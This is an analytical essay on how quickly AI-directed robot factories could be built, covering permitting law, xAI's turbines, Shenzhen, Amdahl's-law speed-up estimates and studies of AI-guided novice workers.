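Two court decisions made it easier for the government to shorten environmental reviews. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding regulations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump finalizes rollback of environmental rules blamed for crimping infrastructure*. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about how much a review should cover. It held that the agency reviewing an 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah didn't have to study the drilling and refining the railway might encourage. By the same reasoning, an agency reviewing a robot factory could leave out the separate mines and power stations that would supply it.

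According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* (2026), these rulings allowed the Trump administration to move faster than in its first term. The administration repealed the government-wide rules and had agencies write their own. According to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), by June 2026 agencies had adopted 195 categorical exclusions under Trump, and the Interior Department had emergency procedures that could approve energy and mineral projects in under 28 days. The department also wants to finish full impact statements within a month, and it completed one of the shorter assessments in 14 days (E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint*). Reviews that fast would fit AI 2027's timetable if courts upheld them.

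An executive order from July 2025 speeds up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and for the power equipment and chips they depend on. It also opens federal land to them. The Department of Energy has picked four of its sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A robot factory wouldn't qualify, but a president could sign a similar order for robots at any time.

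Congress has moved more slowly. In 2023 it set a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements, and a 2025 budget law lets developers pay a fee to have one finished within a year. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act. Federal funding alone would no longer trigger a review under the bill, according to Foley Hoag's *SPEED Act Passes House*, and opponents would have 150 days to sue instead of six years (Inside Climate News, *As Congress Takes a New Swing at Bipartisan Permitting Reform*). Senators from both parties agreed on a permitting bill in September 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals*), and the full Senate passed it after the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*.

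Some states have removed obstacles that federal reforms can't. In 2025 California exempted advanced manufacturing plants on industrial land from its environmental review law, which is often stricter than NEPA. West Virginia created a small version of a special zone by barring counties and towns from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state has certified.

### What emergency powers can override

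Presidents usually use the Defense Production Act of 1950 when they want industry to make something quickly. It lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', direct scarce materials to particular uses, and support new capacity with loans, grants and purchase commitments. In a robot buildout, the government could use it to give the special economic zones priority for transformers or grinding machines.

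The act doesn't waive environmental laws, zoning or building codes. It once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

Other laws contain narrow exemptions. The president can excuse a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years at a time, if the technology to meet them isn't available and national security requires it. But the plant would still need its construction permit.

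A president would need Congress to waive every legal requirement at once, and Congress has granted such a power before. A 2005 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement that would slow the building of barriers on the Mexican border, and opponents can challenge the waivers only on constitutional grounds. Administrations of both parties have used it, sometimes waiving more than two dozen laws in one notice. A few similar lines in a defence bill could create the special economic zones in AI 2027. The border waivers didn't remove every delay, because much of the border land in Texas is private and the government spent years acquiring it.

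Without such a law, building a factory in a zone on federal land could be slower than building one on private land. The lease would be a federal decision, so it would trigger the NEPA review that a factory on private land can avoid.

### xAI's gas turbines

xAI has shown how fast an American company can build when officials are willing to help. In 2024 it turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 AI processors, which it says took 122 days. The grid couldn't supply enough power in time, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, as many as 35 of them, without an air permit. County officials treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need one. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, and its air pollution board upheld it that December, according to The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical*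 (2025).

xAI did the same thing on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre just across the state line. Most of the dates in the table come from Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's regulator tells xAI that its turbines won't need permits |
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs turbines |
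| March 2026 | The state issues an air permit for the site |
| April 2026 | The NAACP, a civil rights group, sues over at least 27 unpermitted turbines |
| June 2026 | The Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the case |
| October 2026 | A federal judge refuses the Justice Department's request, then xAI's |
| November 2026 | A state board upholds the permit for 41 permanent turbines |
| July 2027 | Deadline for removing the last unpermitted turbines |

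Mississippi's regulator had reasoned that the turbines at xAI's Southaven plant were mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. A federal judge ruled that this didn't make the plant a mobile source, and that the regulator's opinion didn't bind the court. She found that building the plant had probably broken the state's air rules, according to The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed*. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.) Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon official had backed the request to dismiss the case, as Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported, but their support didn't stop the Clean Air Act lawsuit from proceeding.

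But xAI got its electricity, and fifteen months after the first turbines arrived, no court had ordered it to shut them down. By the summer of 2026 it was relying on 69 unpermitted turbines, and an agreement with the state gave it until July 2027 to replace them with a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. In November the state board confirmed the permit for the permanent turbines (Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). If xAI had waited for the March permit before installing anything, it would have lost at least seven months.

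The lawsuit is ongoing, and the NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. That comes to as much as $45 million a year for a single violation, or $1.2 billion a year if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. A data centre of this size costs tens of billions of dollars, so even the larger penalty might not deter a company that badly wanted to be first.

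Building this quickly puts neighbours at risk from pollution. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. A permit would normally have required the company to control that pollution before it started the turbines.

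xAI's record suggests that official permit times overstate the delay for a builder with money and local support. It is weaker evidence about factories. A data centre is mostly a building full of equipment that other companies have already made, and xAI didn't have to invent a production process or ramp up a line.

### What Shenzhen's special status changed

China created Shenzhen, its best-known special economic zone, in 1980 in a mostly rural area next to Hong Kong. Foreign companies there paid lower taxes and could import parts duty-free if they exported the finished goods. They could also hire workers on contracts, at a time when the state assigned most urban workers to permanent jobs. In 1987 the city held the first public auction of land-use rights in Communist China.

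Shenzhen's economy grew about 58% a year from 1980 to 1984, doubling roughly every 18 months. That is close to the one-year doubling in AI 2027's special economic zones, but Shenzhen's economy started so small that a few new factories could make a large difference.

China opened three other zones at around the same time, with similar privileges. Over the same four years, Zhuhai grew about 32% a year, Xiamen 13% and Shantou only 9%, slightly less than the country as a whole. So lighter rules can't explain most of Shenzhen's success. Shenzhen also had Hong Kong's investors, managers and port next door, and it drew migrants from all over China. Its early factories mostly did simple assembly with imported parts, and the dense network of electronics suppliers that now helps robot makers took decades to develop.

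There is a case for putting special economic zones for robot production where suppliers already are. A zone around Detroit would be more likely to grow quickly than one in an empty desert with the same legal privileges, even if the desert had fewer neighbours to object.

### Procedure and choice

Some delays happen because a government has decided to wait, and others because the procedure is slow, as when an agency with too few biologists takes two years to write a report. An AI could draft that report and answer thousands of public comments within days. Some field studies would still take a season, and the public would still need time to read the results.

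Faster permit processing doesn't help projects that a government has chosen to delay or block. In July 2026 New York's governor stopped new permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, while the state writes rules to protect the grid, the environment and electricity customers (Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). The Trump administration speeds up permits for mines and drilling, but two senior Democrats who negotiated the Senate bill complain that it has repeatedly acted to block large wind farms.

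People who can't stop a project by voting can sometimes delay it by suing over a mistake in its review. If Congress makes it harder to sue, some opponents will probably push for outright bans instead. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) finds that governments increasingly act before a developer has proposed anything.

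### If one place refuses

Binder expects regulation to slow the robots but not stop them, because a ban would only move the factories to another state or country. He argues in AI Frontiers that even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. Countries would remain tempted to allow the robots, because any that did would be much richer within a few years.

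Data centres support his argument at the local level. More than 300 local bans have delayed only three American projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Many of the bans are in places where nobody planned to build, and a developer who meets resistance in one county can usually find another with a power line and a council that supports the project.

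Countries are harder to substitute for one another because a robot buildout needs advanced chips, precision parts and a large industrial workforce, and few countries have all of these. An agreement between the United States and China, backed by controls on chip exports, might hold for several years even if it eventually failed. Competition also doesn't always lead governments to change policy. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while China was building dozens. Binder could fairly reply that Germany gave up much less than a country would by refusing an economy that doubles every year or two.

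Robots would also give people more reasons to object than data centres do. People who live near data centres worry about noise, water and electricity bills. With robot factories, people would also fear that they could lose their jobs to the robots and that a superintelligence with millions of bodies could be impossible to control. The high pay in AI 2027's zones might win local support but wouldn't ease fears about safety. An authoritarian government could ignore such objections more easily, which might give it an advantage in an industrial race.

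Binder's argument is about whether the buildout would ever happen, so it is little help in predicting the first year. A government could hold up the first factories for a long time before giving in to competition. If Congress adopted a one-year pause like New York's in mid-2028 and applied it to robot factories, it would last until well after the month in which AI 2027 has the zones producing a million robots.

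## How much delay could better planning remove?

People who expect a fast buildout argue that superintelligence could make long lead times much shorter, because much of the time it takes to open a factory goes into designing it, making decisions, and waiting for someone to notice and fix problems. The time saved would depend on how much of a project is thinking and how much is physical work that takes just as long whoever plans it.

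### A formula for the speed-up

A project's critical path is the chain of dependent steps that fixes the shortest time in which it can finish. Suppose the path takes T months, and a share p of it is thinking and coordination. If AI does that share s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the new time is

T × [(1 − p) + p/s].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computers with many processors. However large s becomes, the project still takes at least (1 − p) of its original time, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

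| Share of thinking and coordination (p) | Speed-up if AI thinks 10 times faster | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |

The fivefold speed-up in AI 2027 therefore needs p to be at least 0.8, however fast the AI is. If the AI thinks only ten times faster than people, p has to be about 0.89.

According to Carscoops, BMW's production chief, Milan Nedeljkovic, said that planning a new plant takes 12 to 24 months, depending on the country, and that construction usually takes one to two years. If planning took two years and construction one, halving the planning time would cut the project from three years to two. Planning's share of the total time, p, would be two-thirds, so even instant planning would make the project only three times faster. If planning took one year and construction two, the limit would be 1.5 times.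 These limits are slightly too low, since construction also involves some thinking.

### A plant that takes 24 months

The next table applies the formula to an imaginary robot plant, using illustrative numbers. The equipment row counts only the time builders spend waiting for machines. Ramp-up includes installing and testing the machines.

| Stage | Months now | Thinking and coordination | Physical work and fixed waits | Months if AI thinks 10 times faster |
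|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Approval | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Equipment delivery | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Construction | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.65 |
| Ramp-up | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 12 | 13.2 |

Thinking takes up half of the path, so p is 0.5. AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the project to just over 13 months, and infinitely fast AI would cut it to 12. Design and approval then take very little time, but construction takes almost as long as before.

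The share of delay that better planning could remove would differ from plant to plant. A company building its tenth copy of the same factory has already done most of the design, so a superintelligence could save less time. A first factory for a new kind of robot would have a longer design phase and ramp-up, and thinking would take up a larger share of both.

### Changing the critical path

The formula assumes that AI follows the same steps in the same order as people do, but a good planner would also change the steps. If the plant were in a special economic zone that waives approvals, the planner could order the machines on the first day, before the design is complete, and have crews work day and night. A site that is busy for 40 hours a week is idle for more than three-quarters of the time, so continuous shifts might cut the physical part of construction from 4.5 months to two. The reduction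 is less than three-quarters because some steps, such as waiting for concrete to harden, don't go faster when crews work around the clock.

The building would then be ready after three months, and the machines would arrive a few days later. With 3.3 months of ramp-up, the whole project would take 6.4 months, nearly four times faster than before. Speeding up construction further wouldn't help, because the crews would have to wait for the machines.

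Most of the remaining time is ramp-up, when engineers run the line, find out what goes wrong and try again. If an AI learned twice as much from each trial, or found half the faults in a simulation beforehand, it could halve this stage. The total would fall to about 4.8 months, a fivefold speed-up. An AI could also redesign the robot so that the plant needed only machines already in stock.

Prefabrication similarly changes the path by moving work from the site to a factory that can do it earlier. The manufacturer Flex says prefabricated modules can speed up data centre construction by 30% (Martucci, 2026, *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%*). Nvidia has announced a standard data centre design that customers could deploy in as little as 14 days, but only at sites that are already prepared (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As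 14 Days*). Preparing a site can take far longer, especially if it needs a new grid connection.

Vernon's *Rapid Construction Techniques* points out that most of the time nobody is working on a house under construction, and that robots able to switch from carpentry to plumbing could work on it almost continuously. Having separate teams make all the pieces at the same time has a drawback, because every piece then has to be accurate from the start, instead of being cut to fit the last one.

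A government with enough money and authority can place orders early, run continuous shifts and waive permits today, and Tesla's Shanghai plant had some of these advantages. AI 2027 measures its fivefold speed-up against a wartime mobilisation that had already used many of these methods, so a superintelligence would have to get the fivefold gain from whatever improvements remained.

### The guesses of Todd and Kokotajlo

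Tesla needs about two years to build a very large factory. Todd's guess of a two- to tenfold speed-up would cut that to between ten weeks and a year. In the formula, p must be at least 0.5 for a twofold gain and at least 0.9 for a tenfold gain, unless AI also changes the path.

Todd also found Kokotajlo's fivefold speed-up plausible, but Kokotajlo treats such estimates as a lower bound if superintelligence is involved at every level. For an upper bound, he would look at what physics and biology allow, such as very small machines that copy themselves.

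Construction projects are badly planned today. Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both. According to nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem*, 88% of data centre projects are delayed before builders have laid the foundations, and 60% slip by more than three months. nPlan sells software for predicting such delays, so it has an interest in making them look serious.

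However, overruns are a poor guide to how much time AI could save. If a two-year project slips by three months, preventing the slip would make it only 1.1 times faster. A fivefold gain would require making the schedule itself much shorter.

AI has already produced some large gains on single tasks. When BMW introduces a new car, it has to check that the car won't hit anything as it moves along the production line. BMW now does this in a simulation that combines construction data with 3D scans of its plants. The check takes three days instead of nearly four weeks, according to Process Excellence Network's *BMW Group transforms global manufacturing operations with advanced digital twin technology*. That is about nine times faster, but the time saved would be only about 3% of a two-year project.

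BMW has also planned whole plants this way. For a battery factory in Bavaria, it combined 62 specialised digital models, which avoided around 25,000 requests for clarification, according to Tarantas News' *BMW's New Battery Plant in Bavaria Built with Digital Twin Technology*. Its car plant in Hungary also had a detailed digital copy, but still took more than three years to get from laying the foundation stone in June 2022 to series production in late 2025. BMW may have had no reason to hurry, since it had timed the plant for a new generation of cars.

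Siemens simulated its plant in Nanjing, China, before building it. Using more than 50 AI applications, the plant cut its lead time by 78% and raised productivity by 14%, according to Railway News' *Siemens Nanjing Reports 14% Productivity Increase, 78% Lead Time Cut* (2026). Lead time here presumably means the time to fill an order, not the time to build the plant. The 78% cut is a factor of 4.5, close to AI 2027's figure. The much smaller rise in productivity suggests that most of the saving came from less waiting.

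Robots are starting to speed up building work as well. Maximo, a company owned by the power producer AES, has used robots to install 100 megawatts of solar panels at one site in California, and Future Timeline (2026) reports that they doubled the speed of construction. If the robots only place panels, and that work is half of the critical path, the whole solar farm would be built 1.3 times as fast.

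*Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction* (Thibault, 2026) describes a paper by the builder Suffolk and MIT that identifies six connected areas where AI could help, each of which can bring further savings later in the project. SynMax, which monitors construction sites, tracked 138 data centres due to open in 2025 and concludes that speed depends mainly on the building method and much less on the company. Meta, for example, built the fastest one, but its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's. An AI could therefore save time just by using the fastest known method everywhere.

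AI and automation have so far made single tasks up to nine times faster, but there is little evidence that they have made whole building projects even twice as fast. None of these systems was a superintelligence, so this doesn't refute Todd's range, and its lower half looks reasonable for a project that starts from an ordinary peacetime schedule. Five is harder to defend as a lower bound. Kokotajlo may be right that a superintelligence would find entirely new ways of making things, but the first factories would still have to use machines that someone can already build.

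### If the chip industry's staff vanished

Planning also depends on knowing how things work, and much industrial know-how is tacit, meaning skilled workers have it but nobody has written it down. In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how much this would slow AI down.

Lee asked what would happen if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

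Cotra answered that companies will already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. She added that AI may also become very good at working things out for itself by reading textbooks, trying something, doing it badly at first and improving.

Lee wasn't sure the profits would be that large. He expects chipmakers have already automated most routine tasks, and he doubts a factory would run much faster without its staff. Cotra replied that the money would come from building more factories, since chipmakers can't expand fast enough to meet demand. Lee accepted that companies would try. But Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies may have less incentive to train AI on the many obscure products further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of those.

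Binder addresses the same problem in the fifth part of his series. He argues that office jobs also depend on tacit knowledge, so any AI that could do all of them would already be good at acquiring it. Many copies could learn in parallel and share what they learned with all the others. He also suspects that the world's text and video contain more know-how than people assume.

He then uses an American database of job tasks to estimate what kind of work an automated industrial economy would need. More than half of the work is either unnecessary without human staff or something a remote worker could do. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes, and 8% is inspecting things and reading instruments. Only about a third requires movement and skilled hands, and half of that takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange the work to suit robots.

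Binder guesses that if everything had to be automated today, machines would be unable to do a few percent of tasks. The hardest are routing loose cables and working by feel in cramped spaces, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel. People could do these tasks during the buildout. He hasn't assessed construction tasks individually, so his optimism about building sites is mostly a general judgement.

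Binder makes a good case that AI could learn tacit knowledge, but a weaker case that it could do so quickly. Some of what a technician knows about a machine comes from watching it fail, and an AI would have to wait for those failures too. That wait could be long in a chip factory, where each batch of wafers takes months to make.

Lee's thought experiment, though, is harsher than AI 2027, where the staff are still there to teach. TSMC's first Arizona factory had experienced staff to teach its new workforce, and it needed about two years after its first machines arrived. That is long for a buildout that is supposed to take one year, but far less than decades.

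### Guiding people who have never done the job

AI 2027's zones rely on workers who follow AI instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, which overlay information on what the wearer sees. Several experiments have tested simpler versions of this setup.

The study closest to factory work is a field experiment described in *Augmented Reality Can Impede Optimization of Production* (Sprovieri, 2022). Fifty workers at a technology company learned two new tasks in making electronic devices, half from paper instructions and half with augmented-reality glasses. The workers with glasses needed 44% less time to master the harder task and 15% less for the easier one. But when both groups repeated the harder task without instructions, those who had used the glasses were 23% slower. Their suggestions for improving the process were also less useful.

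A 44% saving means learning about 1.8 times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate for Forethought includes a similar gain, a factor of two, from better workers. The weaker memory would matter little if the workers always wore their glasses. The weaker suggestions would matter more, because the AI would have to find most of the improvements itself.

Chatbots have been less help with difficult laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Half could use the best chatbots of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

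The chatbots seemed to help with the earlier steps. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group got through. The chatbot group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. But the chatbots often gave wrong answers on a harder task that involved choosing the right materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners needed to see the movements as well as read about them. Participants also had to know what to ask, and they sent only about 23 messages a day. An AI that watched continuously could correct mistakes that the worker hadn't noticed.

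Heart scans are a better test of that kind of guidance, because the software analyses the image and gives instructions for moving the probe. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 240 patients each had one scan from an expert and one from a beginner with AI guidance. Five cardiologists who didn't know who had done each scan found no significant difference in what they could assess. The software recorded a clip automatically when the image met its quality threshold, and 99.7% of these clips were usable, compared with 40.5% of those that beginners recorded manually. The manual clips probably came from harder cases, so automatic recording may explain only some of that gap.

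The results were worse in rural Australia. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) trained ten nurses, doctors and health workers for about a day and had them scan 181 patients. The trainees got usable images from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients and from near the tip of the heart in 55%. Only 45% of the scans were good enough from both positions. Users seemed to improve after their first ten scans, but this effect disappeared when Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between users, so some people may have been better from the start.

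Guidance therefore works best when the task is narrow and the AI can see what the worker is doing, as in many assembly jobs. Setting up a new production line is more like the laboratory experiment than the heart scan, because the hard part is finding out what has gone wrong. A superintelligence should be far better at diagnosis than a chatbot from 2025, but nobody has tested whether good instructions can make up for a worker's lack of manual skill in precision work.

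### When robots start building robots

Robots could eventually speed up the physical work too. Todd expects companies to use the first humanoids to build more factories around the clock. Denain and Rivière agree that robots building robots would speed up production, but only after the first few waves of new plants.

This is partly because robots can only help with work that remains after they are built. If monthly output doubled every two months through 2028 and reached a million in December, factories would make fewer than 400,000 robots by the end of June and about three million in the second half of the year. Most of those robots would arrive too late to help build the plants that were running by December.

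A shortage of labour wouldn't hold up the first wave either. A rich country can easily find the 40,000 builders that Denain and Rivière allow for ten million humanoids a year, and more labour wouldn't make gear-grinding machines arrive sooner. On Binder's figures, even 400,000 capable robots could replace about 1.6 million full-time employees. The first robots would be most useful on night shifts and in parts factories that couldn't find enough skilled workers.

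Labour would become scarce in a much larger buildout. With the same number of workers for a given output, making a billion robots a year would take a hundred times as many people, or about four million to build the assembly plants and four to twelve million to run them. The American construction industry employs roughly eight million people. Mines, power stations and parts factories would need millions more, so an expansion of that size would depend on robots doing most of the work.

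Even then, robots would have to build factories very quickly to match the fastest forecasts. Forethought estimates that a five-month doubling time would mean building factories about 50 times faster than today. That is five times the upper end of Todd's range, and Davidson and Hadshar think it would probably require major new technology. A slower pace would still produce rapid growth. If each wave of plants took 6.4 months, as in the earlier example, robots from the first wave could start work on the second in the seventh month, and the second wave would open after about a year.
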